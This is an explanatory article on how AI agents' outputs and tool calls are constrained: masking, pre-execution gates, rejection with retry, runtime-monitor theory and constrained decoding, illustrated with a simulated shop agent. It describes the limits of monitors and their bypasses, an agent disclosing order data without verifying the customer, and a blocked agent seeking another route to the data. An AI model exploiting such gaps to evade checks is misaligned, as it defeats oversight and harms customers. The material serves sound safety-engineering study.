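# Constraining AI outputs in advance versus rejecting them afterward

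## Three points at which an output can be constrained

An AI system's output may be text, such as an answer to a customer, or an action, such as a change to a database. Developers usually want to prevent certain outputs, and they can do this at three points. They can remove the forbidden options before the system chooses. They can let the system choose, then block or replace the choice before it takes effect. Or they can let the system finish, check the result, and, if it breaks a rule, discard it and have the system try again.

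For example, *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service conversations for testing AI agents, includes a written policy for an online shop. Before giving out information about orders, the agent must identify the customer by finding the account that matches an email address or a name and zip code. This rule applies even when customers volunteer their account ID, and the benchmark's successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), keeps it.

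Agents do break this rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a simulated customer, Sofia Li, asked to return a digital camera and gave an order number. The agent immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details without first verifying the customer's identity. A guard, a second language model that checked the agent's output against the policy, did not stop the lookup.

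### How an agent produces text and actions

At the center of such an agent is a language model, which generates text in small units, or tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given all the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. If xₜ is the token at position t, the probability of a whole reply to a given prompt is the product

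P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The software draws each token at random, so the same prompt can yield different replies, and asking again after a bad reply can help. Before each draw, the software has a full list of candidates and can remove some of them. Kamath and colleagues point out that commercial providers do not give outside developers the probabilities of all tokens, so not everyone can use this step to constrain the output.

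A model needs tools to act. A tool is a function that the developer has described to the model, such as `get_order_details`, which takes an order number and returns the order. The model cannot run the function itself. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the process in five steps. The application sends the model a request along with a list of tools, and the model answers with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments. The application then runs the matching code, sends the result back, and receives either a final answer or more tool calls. A tool call is therefore only a request, and it has no effect unless the developer's code carries it out.

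An agent is a model running in this loop. It chooses an action, receives an observation and chooses again, until it produces text with no tool call. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a fuller loop with stages for perceiving, planning, acting, reflecting and learning, and a different safeguard for each. They also stress that a minor error early in a run can grow into a serious action later, which cannot happen with a single reply.

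The trace is the record of actions and observations so far. *No Action Without a NOD* (2026) reproduces one from the τ-bench shop. James Sanchez of Chicago wants to exchange a camera but doesn't have his order number or email address at hand. The agent asks for his zip code, and he gives 60623. The agent then calls `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, which returns the account `james_sanchez_3954`. Order details appear only after this step, so the trace complies with the identification rule.

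A specification is the precise rule that separates permitted outputs or traces from forbidden ones. Kamath and colleagues give one for the order lookup. Before any call to `get_order_details`, the trace must contain a successful call to `find_user_id_by_email`, the account returned by that call must own the order, and the order must exist. The checker is the component that decides whether an output meets the specification. It can pass a bad output, which is a miss, or refuse a good one, which is a false alarm.

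Turning a policy into a specification already involves choices. Kamath and colleagues' example formula mentions email as the only means of identification. A checker that applied it literally would refuse James Sanchez his own order, although the shop's policy accepts a name and zip code.

### The same rule at each point

The earliest intervention is to leave `get_order_details` off the agent's list of tools until the trace contains a successful identification. OpenAI offers a setting that restricts the model's calls to a subset of its tools. Software with access to the token probabilities can get the same result by masking, which gives zero probability to every token that leads to the forbidden call. Without the lookup, the agent will probably ask for an email address, though the constraint doesn't force it to.

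Hiding the tool enforces only part of the rule. Once Sofia Li has identified herself, the lookup tool returns to the list, and the agent could then use it on another customer's order. The call's arguments therefore have to be restricted too. One way, based on OpenAI's general advice to developers, is to have code supply any value the application already has, such as an order number, and give the model no argument to fill in for it.

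A developer can instead leave the tool available and inspect each call before running it. With the checks in OpenAI's *Guardrails*, the software can skip the call and send the agent a message instead, such as one saying that it must identify the customer first. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer's script can deny a call or rewrite its input. A person can also do the checking. In an example from OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a support agent's order cancellations wait until someone approves them. Rather than only refusing a forbidden action, the software could replace it with a permitted one, such as asking for the customer's email address.

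Under the last method, rejection with retry, the agent runs to the end. It looks up the order and writes a reply listing the contents, which a checker reviews before the customer sees it. The checker finds no identification in the trace, so the software discards the reply and the model generates another. The customer learns nothing, but the lookup has already happened, so the method has enforced a slightly different rule, that the agent may not *tell* an unidentified customer about an order. That may be good enough for a read from the shop's own database, provided the details do not appear in a later reply. It would not be good enough for a refund, because discarding the reply would hide the refund from the customer without reversing it.

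### When a check runs and how it decides

The timing of a check and the kind of checker are separate choices. An exact checker is a program that computes whether the specification holds. A statistical checker, usually another trained model, estimates whether it does, so it has some rate of misses and false alarms. Either kind can run at any time, so early checks are not necessarily stricter than late ones.

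| When the check runs | Exact checker | Statistical checker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the choice | A rule that drops the lookup from the tool list until identification succeeds | A model that screens the customer's request before the agent starts |
| Before the effect | A script that searches the trace for a successful identification | A model that reads the proposed call and judges it against the policy |
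| After the effect | A program that compares logged lookups with logged identifications | A classifier that rates replies the customer has already read |

Commercial products mix these approaches. Anthropic lets developers attach either a script or a prompt sent to a Claude model before a tool call. Microsoft's Foundry service supports scanning at four points and uses classification models to flag risks.

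How often agents follow policies can depend heavily on the kind of checker. Kamath and colleagues compared guards on agents built from open-weight models, whose parameters are public. With no guard, the agents followed the policies 37.79% of the time on average. This rose to 73.8% with DynaGuard, the guard model that let the Sofia Li lookup through, and to 100% with an exact solver that checked each call against a formal specification.

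An exact check is exact only about the rule it applies, however. One sample check in OpenAI's documentation, meant to keep secrets out of tool calls, refuses any text containing the characters "sk-". It detects those characters without error, but it would also refuse a harmless sentence containing the word "risk-averse" and would pass a password that doesn't contain "sk-".

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, found the same gap on a larger scale. They wrote a program that sorts tool calls by how reversible they are, and it applied its declared rules correctly in all 738 test cases. Sufi then rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving suggestions from an AI system, and the ratings matched the program's labels for only 75. The program's perfect test score evidently did not settle whether its rules were right, though one coauthor's AI-assisted review is weak evidence about which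 labels are correct.

### Undoing text and undoing actions

A late check is useful only if there is still time to act on what it finds. For text, that depends on whether anyone has read it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into its context, meaning the text and information it has accumulated, and the changes it has made to the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can only partly reverse changes to the world. A draft reply that nobody has received is part of the context, so discarding it wastes some time and computation but harms no one.

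Designers can choose to hold text back until it has been checked, but this delays the reply. Many services stream each token as the model generates it because users notice the wait for a complete answer; NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* treats the time to the first token as critical. Under the default mode in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the service holds back chunks of a streamed reply until it has scanned them, which adds delay. In a Microsoft service, a filtered reply that is not streamed normally returns no content, while a streamed reply reaches the user segment by segment until the filter catches something. Text the user has already read is like an action that has already been executed, because a check can no longer prevent it.

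Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes by how far they can be undone. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file has an exact inverse, which is deleting it. Booking a ticket has no exact inverse, but the buyer can cancel for a fee, which counts as compensation. Settling a payment or deleting data that has no backup cannot be remedied. A better model would not make these actions reversible, because the limit lies in the available actions rather than in the planning.

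Disclosures are harder to classify. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class the intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. They hold that an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, someone has the authority to write it back, and no outside party has seen or acted on the change. Their view fits the shop better. If the person asking about the camera was not Sofia Li, a stranger now has her order details, and neither an apology nor a backup can undo that.

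Irreversible actions are fairly common among the tools that agents use. In draft labels for 536 tools, Waghmare and Sufi classed 203 as affecting the outside world and 115 of those as irreversible. Even an undo that works can do damage. In all eight of their file trials where someone else edited the file after the agent did, restoring a saved copy erased that person's work. There is also little research on the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, counts only 27 works out of 435 with any rollback mechanism, and fewer still that can undo effects outside the system.

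So for actions, the important distinction is whether a check happens before or after execution. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a check before a tool call can block it, while a check afterward can only report back to the model, because the "tool already ran". A check can also unintentionally come too late. OpenAI's software by default runs the check on a user's request in parallel with the agent to save time, so the agent may have used its tools before the check triggers.

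### Four terms of comparison

The mechanisms differ in the rules they can express. A fixed list of tools is enough to enforce "never issue refunds", but "identify the customer before any lookup" requires a checker with access to the trace. Some rules cannot be checked at all, such as "answer every customer eventually", because there is no point at which they are definitely violated. The theory of runtime monitoring calls these liveness properties and distinguishes them from safety properties, whose violations occur at a definite point.

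They also differ in what they guarantee. An exact check before execution can ensure that no forbidden call runs, but only if every call passes through it. Calls can bypass the check unnoticed. For example, OpenAI's tool checks cover functions that developers define, but not its hosted tools or the built-in tool for running shell commands. A statistical checker offers an error rate at best, and that rate may not hold for customers trying to get around the checker.

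Constraints can add delay and computation, and can also stop an agent from doing useful work. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that vetoed any tool call without a sufficiently reliable way to undo it. The gate raised the average scores of four out of six models on airline tasks, but lowered the scores of five out of six on retail tasks, where one model fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The retail scores probably fell because shop customers often request actions that are hard to reverse, and the gate blocked some of them. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the gate prevented.

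Finally, the mechanisms fail in different ways. An agent without the lookup tool may invent the contents of the order. An agent whose call is blocked may repeat the call or look for another way to get the data. When a rejected reply is retried, each new attempt is another chance for a fallible checker to miss a bad one.

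## What a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce

A runtime monitor is a program that intercepts another program's actions before they take effect. Examples include firewalls and software that checks an agent's tool calls. Since 2000, computer scientists have proved results about which rules a monitor can enforce. This depends largely on what the monitor can do with the actions it intercepts. A monitor that can only halt the program can enforce fewer rules than one that can also delay actions and release them later.

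### Safety and liveness

A safety property is a rule that nothing bad ever happens, such as the shop's identification rule. A liveness property is a rule that something good eventually happens, such as "every payment is eventually confirmed".

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness its formal definition. Write P(σ) for "trace σ satisfies the rule", where a trace may be finite or endless. The two definitions are then:

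- Safety: whenever P(σ) is false, σ begins with some finite trace σ′ such that P(τ) is false for every τ that begins with σ′.
- Liveness: for every finite trace σ, there is some τ that begins with σ and for which P(τ) is true.

Alpern and Schneider also showed that every rule that permits or forbids each trace on its own is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. In "Identify the customer before any lookup, and eventually answer her," the first clause is the safety property and the second is the liveness property. Only the rule that permits every trace is itself both a safety property and a liveness property.

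### Why halting enforces only safety

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that monitors whose only response to a coming violation is to halt the program can enforce only safety properties.

1. The monitor has a record of one run and no others. The rule must therefore be one that each run satisfies or violates on its own.
2. The monitor has no information about future actions, and the program may stop at any moment. If the trace would now violate the rule, the monitor cannot let it stand in the hope that a later action will repair it. So the rule must be one where every continuation of a violating trace is also a violation.
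3. The monitor can only halt the program after a finite number of steps. Every violating run, even an endless one, must therefore begin with a finite trace that already violates the rule.

Together, these conditions define safety. The payment rule fails at the second step. If the monitor lets a payment through, the program may stop before confirming it, but if the monitor halts the program before the payment, it also cuts off runs in which a confirmation would have followed.

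The monitor for a rule within the limit can be very simple. Schneider's example, "send no message after reading a file", needs a machine with two states. It starts in the first state and moves to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no transition for sending a message, so an attempt to send one halts the program. Several such monitors running together enforce all their rules, so a developer can split a long policy into parts and write a monitor for each.

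### Four kinds of monitor

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied what a monitor gains when it can do more than halt a program. They required a monitor that enforces a rule to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if every sequence of actions it lets out obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any sequence that already obeys the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a monitor that blocks everything is sound for any rule that permits doing nothing. The theory's limits therefore apply to enforcing a rule without disturbing runs that comply with it.

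A runtime monitor can be modeled as an automaton, a machine that reads the program's actions one at a time and whose output depends on the action and the machine's current state. For example, a program in a market may take n apples and pay for n apples in either order, but it may not do one without the other. Suppose the program issues take(2) and then pay(2). The whole sequence is valid, but take(2) alone is not, and when take(2) arrives the monitor has no way to determine whether pay(2) will follow.

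Schneider's monitor, a truncation automaton, can only allow an action or halt the program. If it allows take(2), the program may stop without paying. If it halts the program, it blocks a purchase that pay(2) would have completed.

A suppression automaton can also drop an action and let the program continue. That doesn't help here, because if it drops take(2) and pay(2) follows, the customer has paid for apples that nobody took.

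An insertion automaton can add actions but not drop them. It could insert its own payment and then allow take(2). But when the program issues its own pay(2), the automaton must either let the customer pay twice or halt the program, which prevents any later valid purchases.

An edit automaton succeeds because it can both drop and add actions. It holds back take(2) until pay(2) arrives, then outputs both actions together. If the program does something else instead, the automaton issues a warning and abandons the purchase before any apples have left the shop.

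The two middle kinds, suppression and insertion, can each enforce some policies that halting cannot. Suppression helps when a risky action is also unnecessary. In another of Ligatti and colleagues' examples, users must log in with authentication, and an unauthenticated login followed by an authenticated one has the same effect as the second alone. The automaton can therefore drop the first login without changing the result, provided the second follows. Insertion helps when a required action does no harm if repeated. Passengers on a San Francisco cable car must show a ticket before or after boarding, and may show it twice, so an automaton can insert that action whenever someone boards without having shown a ticket. Neither kind of automaton can handle the other's example.

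However, these gains depend on a loose reading of transparency, which lets the monitor delay or rearrange actions as long as the overall meaning stays the same. Ligatti and colleagues also considered a strict reading, under which the monitor must pass each action of a valid sequence before reading the next. Under this strict reading, all four automata enforce exactly the safety properties if the program may issue any sequence of actions. The reason is similar to Schneider's second step. If an invalid trace had a valid continuation, the monitor would have to alter the trace in case the program stopped there, and leave it alone in case the program went on.

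They recommend the strict reading for interactive programs in which an action must return a value before the program can continue. An agent using tools is usually such a program. For example, it cannot write a reply about an order until a lookup returns the order's details, so a monitor that held back the lookup would leave the agent waiting. For many tool calls, then, the more powerful monitors probably have no advantage over one that refuses bad calls.

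### Holding actions back

If delay is acceptable and every run eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that permits doing nothing and that an algorithm can check on a single trace. It stores actions without executing them until the sequence so far is valid, then outputs the stored actions and starts again. Databases use the same idea when they record a transaction's steps and apply them only once the transaction is complete.

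Some programs, such as web servers, are meant to run indefinitely, and for them the technique has limits. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), defined a class of rules they called infinite renewal properties. A rule belongs to this class if, for every endless trace σ,

P(σ) is true ⇔ P(σ′) is true for infinitely many finite traces σ′ that begin σ.

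An endless run is valid exactly when it keeps reaching points where everything so far is valid. At each of these points the edit automaton can release what it has stored, so it eventually outputs all of a valid run but only the longest valid beginning of an invalid one.

Every safety property is an infinite renewal property, and so are some rules that are not safety properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". To enforce this rule, the automaton stores all actions until the audit arrives and then releases them.

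Other liveness properties fall outside the class. One example is the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. Suppose a program always opens the next resource before closing the last one. Its endless run is valid because it eventually closes each resource, but some resource is open at every moment after the start, so the automaton never reaches a point where it can release anything. The rule "answer every customer eventually" has the same problem if a new customer always arrives before the agent has answered the previous one.

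Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce every infinite renewal property for which the empty trace is valid and an algorithm can decide whether any given finite trace is valid. The automaton can go slightly beyond this class in one case, when only one valid continuation remains and the automaton can compute it and output the rest itself. They also made Schneider's limit exact. If the monitor can stop any action, a truncation automaton can enforce a safety property, in the strict sense of leaving valid sequences identical, if and only if the property meets the same two conditions.

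Holding actions back also takes memory. The market automaton needs infinitely many states because it has to remember n, which can be any number. For monitors with a fixed number of states, *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu, 2021) cites an exact limit found by Beauquier and colleagues. If a rule is represented as a finite machine that reads the trace and has some states marked as valid, a finite edit automaton can enforce the rule only if every loop in the machine passes through a valid state. Otherwise the program could go around the loop any number of times while the monitor stored more and more actions. The audit rule fails this test because a program can do any amount of work before its audit.

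A runtime monitor can enforce many practical rules. Lanotte and colleagues used finite edit automata as monitors for industrial controllers, which repeat a short cycle of reading sensors and sending commands. The monitors suppress wrong commands and issue correct ones when a compromised controller fails to. They built the monitors on separate hardware and tested them against five pieces of malware in a simulated water-treatment plant.

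The most serious limit for agents comes from their interaction with the outside world. To hold back an action, the monitor has to let the program continue as if the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this is impossible for an email if the program then waits for a reply, because the recipient hasn't received the message. A monitor also can't safely delay an action whose effect depends on when it happens, and it can't insert some actions, such as those that require a secret key only the program has.

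### Events a monitor can only observe

Schneider considered two versions of a rule against keeping users waiting. "No user waits forever" is not a safety property, because access may always come later, but "no user waits longer than a fixed maximum" is one, because the violation is final once the time has passed. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) showed why a monitor usually cannot enforce such a deadline, even though it is a safety property.

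They divided events into those that a monitor can prevent, which they called controllable, and those that it can only observe. The ticking of a clock is only observable. Suppose the rule is that a delivery must follow every request within three ticks. The trace

request, tick, tick, tick

still obeys the rule, but a fourth tick without a delivery breaks it. The monitor cannot stop the fourth tick. It could have refused the request, but then it would also refuse requests that the program was going to meet on time, and so it would not be transparent.

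A monitor may still be able to enforce a rule that mentions time, if the rule is broken by an action that the monitor can prevent. Basin and colleagues give the example "allow no login for three time units after a failure". The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the clock ticks, but it can count the ticks and refuse any login that comes too soon.

They prove that a monitor that can only halt the program can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. Every violating trace must include an event that the monitor can prevent, not just observe, after which no continuation is permitted. An algorithm must be able to decide whether a finite trace is the beginning of a permitted one. The empty trace must also be permitted. When the rule is written as a finite-state machine, an algorithm can determine in advance whether a monitor can enforce it. No such algorithm exists for rules written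 as machines with an added stack, which can describe nested sequences of any depth.

Khoury and Hallé (2018), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, refined the division further by separating the power to stop an action from the power to add one. In their classification, for example, a monitor can stop an email but cannot write one that the program never requested, and it can add a delay before a request but cannot remove a delay that the program has caused. Earlier theories are special cases in which the monitor can stop every action (Schneider) or both stop and add every action (Ligatti and colleagues). In Khoury and Hallé's version of the renewal condition, the monitor needs both powers over every action it holds back.

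A monitor may be able to enforce a deadline if it can make the delivery itself. It would wait until shortly before time runs out, then step in if the AI still hasn't delivered. An online shop's monitor could send a standard acknowledgment of a customer's message this way, but it probably couldn't supply a correct answer to a difficult question.

### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules can only be checked by comparing traces. Suppose a shop leaves late refunds to the agent's discretion. Sofia Li asks for a refund 40 days after her purchase and gets it, while James Sanchez asks in the same circumstances and does not. Each trace is acceptable on its own, but together they violate the rule that the agent must treat customers in the same circumstances equally. A monitor that checks each conversation separately would have to pass both.

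Leaks of information have the same structure. A reply reveals a secret if it would have been different had the secret been different, and checking this requires a second run. Schneider used information flow as his example of a policy that fails the first step of his argument. A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on each run alone. Forbidding all messages after the program reads a file stops leaks through messages, but also blocks harmless ones. Similarly, a shop could ensure equal treatment on late refunds by refusing all of them after 30 days, but its agent would lose the discretion the shop wanted it to have.

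Another option is to give the monitor a shared log, so that all conversations count as one long trace. It could then detect that Sofia Li got a refund and require one for James Sanchez. This would cover customers who contact the shop and whose cases the monitor can match. The log would not show whether the agent would have refused Sofia Li under a different name, because that conversation never took place.

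### Gates on an agent's tool calls

The results so far were not written with language models in mind. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) adapts the theory to agents that use tools. Its monitor, called a gate, examines each proposed tool call and can allow it, block it or replace it with another. A blocked call has no effect, and the agent carries on. Calls that go through can't be undone, and the values in them can range without limit, such as any recipient and any amount of money.

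The gate has a fixed set of states and registers, plus counters, and it can keep a separate counter for each recipient. It can therefore enforce a rule like "transfer no more than a set amount to any recipient per day", even if the number of recipients keeps growing. For questions of meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data, Ray first assumes an oracle that always answers correctly.

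Under these assumptions, he proved that a gate can soundly and transparently enforce a rule that permits at least one trace if and only if the rule is a safety property and a machine with this kind of memory can recognize which finite traces are still good. The "if" direction is simple, because the gate can run that machine and block any call that would make the trace bad.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some endless trace violates the rule, although each of its finite beginnings could still continue into a valid trace. At every step, the proposed call might belong to a valid trace, so a transparent gate has to allow it. The gate therefore allows the entire violating trace. Randomizing the gate's decisions does not prevent this.

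Ray's example of a rule beyond the limit is that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton could hold each payment until its confirmation arrived, but a gate has to decide on the payment immediately and cannot reverse it once the money has moved.

Ray also proved that letting a gate substitute calls does not enlarge the set of rules it can enforce. This is consistent with the earlier hierarchy. An edit automaton gains a great deal from dropping and adding actions, but most of that gain comes from waiting to see what the program does next, and a gate that substitutes a call immediately does not wait. Substitution can still make the gate more useful, since a safe alternative may serve the customer better than a refusal.

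An enforceable rule may still be impossible to analyze. For example, a developer might check for mistakes by asking whether a set of rules could ever block anything. Ray showed that no algorithm can answer this in general if the rules may use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. An algorithm can answer it, though it may take a lot of computation, if counters only increase and each test compares a counter with a constant. Rules restricted in this way can still express spending caps, "send nothing after the user revokes access", and "authenticate before access", which is the form of the shop's identification rule.

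### When the checker can be wrong

A rule like "say nothing harmful" has the form of a safety property, since a harmful statement cannot be unsaid. But no oracle exists to decide what counts as harmful, so in practice the decision falls to a fallible judge. Ray's second group of results concerns the best any gate can do with such a judge.

Let β be the miss rate, the share of violating actions that the gate allows, and let α be the false-alarm rate, the share of compliant actions that it blocks. For a given limit on β and given information about each action, there is a lowest possible α. These lowest values, plotted for every β, form a frontier. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a gate can reach this frontier by blocking the actions whose observed features are most common among violating actions relative to compliant ones, and deciding borderline cases at random if necessary.

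Suppose a judge flags 80% of violating actions and 10% of compliant ones, and the gate has no other information. Blocking every flagged action gives a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. To halve the miss rate, the gate must also block half of the unflagged actions at random, which raises the false-alarm rate to 55%, and to eliminate misses it must block every action.

No rule or combination of models can get below the frontier using only the same information. Better information, such as a record of whether an instruction came from the user or from a web page, can lower the frontier. So when a judge's errors are unacceptable, adjusting its threshold will only exchange one kind of error for the other.

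The frontier assumes that the gate's decisions do not affect what the agent proposes later. Ray showed how much this matters with a small example. Agents A and B each propose two actions, and the judge gives every action the same score, so the scores provide no information. For both agents, the first action is a violation half the time. If the gate allows it, the second action is always harmless for both agents. If the gate blocks it, A's second action is still always harmless, but B's is again a violation half the time.

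A gate that must stop every violation has to block both agents' first action and the second agent's next action. It therefore blocks half a compliant action on average for the first agent and a whole one for the second. The two agents behave identically without a gate, so logs of an unguarded agent are not enough to predict how much useful work a gate will block.

### Masking, blocking and retrying as forms of monitoring

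Blocking a tool call before it runs fits the theory directly. A monitor that ends the conversation acts as a truncation automaton, and one that refuses the call but lets the agent continue acts as a suppression automaton. A monitor that replaces the call combines suppression with insertion, but it enforces only safety properties unless it delays the call.

None of these papers places masking or rejection with retry in the hierarchy, so this paragraph is an inference from their definitions. Checking a finished reply before anyone reads it is a form of buffering, because the software holds back every token and then releases all of them or none. Since a reply is finite, this method can enforce any rule that an algorithm can check on a complete reply. An example is "a reply that mentions a refund must also state the return period", which a reply may break halfway through and satisfy by the end.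 Software that streams the reply loses this ability, and the buffer does not cover tool calls that the agent makes while producing the reply.

The classical theory takes the program's stream of actions as given. When an edit automaton receives an invalid sequence, it can output the valid beginning or insert actions of its own, but it cannot make the program generate another sequence. Retrying does this with a model, and masking intervenes earlier by limiting which sequences the model can produce.

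The closest classical counterpart to masking is Ligatti and colleagues' analysis of programs that can issue only certain sequences of actions. In their example, a program must close all its resources before it exits, and a system inserts the closing commands at every exit in advance. A truncation automaton could not normally enforce this rule, but here it can let a resource stay open temporarily because every run is certain to close it. Masking could provide a similar guarantee for an agent. If the agent's only option after a payment is to confirm it, a simple gate can let the payment through, provided that the agent keeps running and the confirmation succeeds.

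The table applies these results to five rules for a shop's agent.

| Rule | Kind of rule | Monitor that only halts or blocks | Monitor that can also hold back or add actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of actions: identify the customer before any lookup | Safety | Yes | Yes, but it needs no extra power |
| Eventual completion: every payment is eventually confirmed | Liveness | No | Yes, if it can delay the payment until the confirmation arrives |
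| Deadline: answer every request within a day | Safety, but the clock causes the violation | No, unless it also refuses requests that the agent would have answered in time | Only if it can supply the answer itself |
| Equal treatment: give the same refund in the same circumstances | Comparison of several runs | No, only a stricter rule for each run | No, for the same reason |
| "Say nothing harmful" | Safety, but with no exact checker | Only with misses, false alarms or both | The same, though a complete reply gives the checker more information |

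## Masking tokens while the text is generated

Masking removes forbidden tokens before the software draws the next token. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can apply their own mask. Users of a commercial model depend on the masks its provider offers, usually as a required output format.

### One decoding step

Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, give a formal account of masked generation. Each step goes as follows.

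1. The model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score, ℓ(v), based on the text so far. Without a mask, the software would turn the scores into probabilities by computing exp(ℓ(v)) for each token and dividing by the total.
2. A program called a completion engine finds the set A of tokens that keep the text completable. A token is in A if the text so far, followed by that token, is the beginning of at least one permitted output. The special token that ends the output is in A only if the text so far is already a permitted output.
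3. The software sets the score of every token outside A to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and draws the next token from them.

The new probability of a token v in A is therefore

q(v) = exp(ℓ(v)) / Σ exp(ℓ(w)), where the sum runs over all tokens w in A,

and q(v) = 0 for every other token. This is not the same as drawing whole outputs and keeping the permitted ones, because the rescaling ignores how likely each token is to lead to a permitted ending.

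Alpay and Senturk prove that masking is sound, meaning that every output that ends with the end token is permitted. This holds because the empty text is completable, each step keeps the text completable, and the end token is available only once the text is a permitted output. However, software also stops generating when it reaches a token limit. If that happens first, the result is only the beginning of a permitted output.

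Because a mask controls the end token, it can enforce some rules that a halting monitor cannot. For example, if a reply that mentions a refund must also state the return period, the mask can withhold the end token until the return period appears. This works even if the software streams the reply, as long as the reply ends normally.

### An automaton for two tool names

Suppose the shop's agent is about to call a tool for a customer who has not identified herself. It may call only `find_user_id_by_email` or `find_user_id_by_name_zip`. A finite automaton with 31 states can represent this rule. It reads the tool's name one character at a time, and its state records how far it has got. The two names share their first 16 characters, so the automaton follows a single path through `find_user_id_by_` and then splits into one branch for `email` and another for `name_zip`. Both branches end with the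 quotation mark that closes the name.

Suppose also that four tokens have practically all the probability at the start of the name.

| Token | Probability before masking | Can it begin a permitted name? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `find` | 0.25 | Yes | 0.83 |
| `cancel` | 0.10 | No | 0 |
| `fi` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.17 |

Without the mask, the agent would most likely have started writing `get_order_details`. With it, the software probably draws `find`, the automaton moves forward four states, and the process repeats. At the split, the mask allows both branches, and the model's probabilities determine which the agent takes.

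Tokens don't always match the units of a grammar. A vocabulary might include the token `email"`, which covers the end of the name and the closing quotation mark, or `_by_n`, which ends one letter into a branch. The software can check such tokens by feeding their characters to the automaton one at a time. It allows a token if the automaton has a transition for every character and ends in a state from which it can still finish. It therefore allows `email"` but rejects `email_` at the last character.

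A token can also end partway through a unit, so that its meaning depends on what comes next. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total. After `1+2`, the mask excludes `+` because it would end the second number at 2, which is even. The mask allows another `2` because the text can still become `1+221`. Their system keeps both readings of the last digit open until the next character shows whether the number has ended.

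The software doesn't have to check the whole vocabulary at each step. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025), the software draws a token and checks only that one. If the token fails, the software sets its probability to zero and draws again from the same list, without running the model again. Each token is as likely to be chosen as it would be with a full mask.

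### Patterns, grammars and lists

Finite automata can represent lists of names, date formats and other regular patterns, but they can become very large. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) built automata for the database language SQL. One that could follow several paths at once needed 7,999 states to read characters and 31,858 to read tokens. An equivalent one that followed a single path needed 57,263 states to read characters, and its token version did not fit in memory.

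A finite automaton can't keep track of unlimited nesting, such as brackets nested to any depth. Context-free grammars can describe such structures, and an engine can enforce them by adding a stack to the automaton to record which brackets are still open. The way a developer writes the grammar affects how much computation this takes. Alpay and Senturk show that two grammars that permit exactly the same texts always produce the same masks. But for an engine that tracks every possible reading of the text, the work per token can stay constant under one grammar and grow with the square of the text's length under the other.

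Commercial services accept a schema that describes the fields and values an output must have, and turn it into a mask. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* limits a request to 20 tools with enforced schemas. It also allows at most 24 optional parameters, because each one roughly doubles part of the grammar's state space. Anthropic rejects schemas that contain themselves, while OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* supports them.

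Such details determine which safety rules a developer can enforce with the mask. OpenAI's schemas can include a maximum for a number, so a shop could cap refunds at $100. Anthropic's can't, so the shop would have to check the amount in its own code. Anthropic also doesn't guarantee the capitalization of values from a fixed list, and advises developers to ignore case when comparing them.

A mask can also use outside data. Code-writing models sometimes invent names for software packages, and an attacker could publish malicious code under an invented name. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a mask that prevents models from inventing package names. The registry of real packages is finite, so an engine can check whether any listed name begins with the characters generated so far. The mask ensures that the package exists, but not that it is safe.

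### When a beginning can still be completed

All of this depends on one computation. The engine must determine whether a given beginning still has a permitted completion. Nagy and colleagues write this condition as

completable(ω) ⇔ there is some text ω′ such that ωω′ is permitted.

For a finite automaton, it is easy to compute whether the beginning of an output can be completed. The engine starts from the states in which the output may end and works backward, marking every state that can lead to one of them. A beginning can be completed exactly when it takes the automaton to a marked state. This works even if there are infinitely many completions, because the automaton has a finite number of states. Exact methods also exist for context-free grammars.

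Rules about what a program means often have no such finite summary. Nagy and colleagues note that completability is then undecidable in general, so no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. This can be true even if an algorithm can check any finished program, because an unfinished program may have infinitely many completions.

The engine then has to approximate. It may reject some beginnings that could be completed, which rules out some good outputs, or accept some that have no permitted completion, which can lead the model into a dead end even though the text has broken no rule yet. Nagy and colleagues take the second risk in their mask for the programming language TypeScript. Their algorithm also checks the finished program, so a dead end can waste computation but cannot produce a forbidden output.

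### Masks for types and program state

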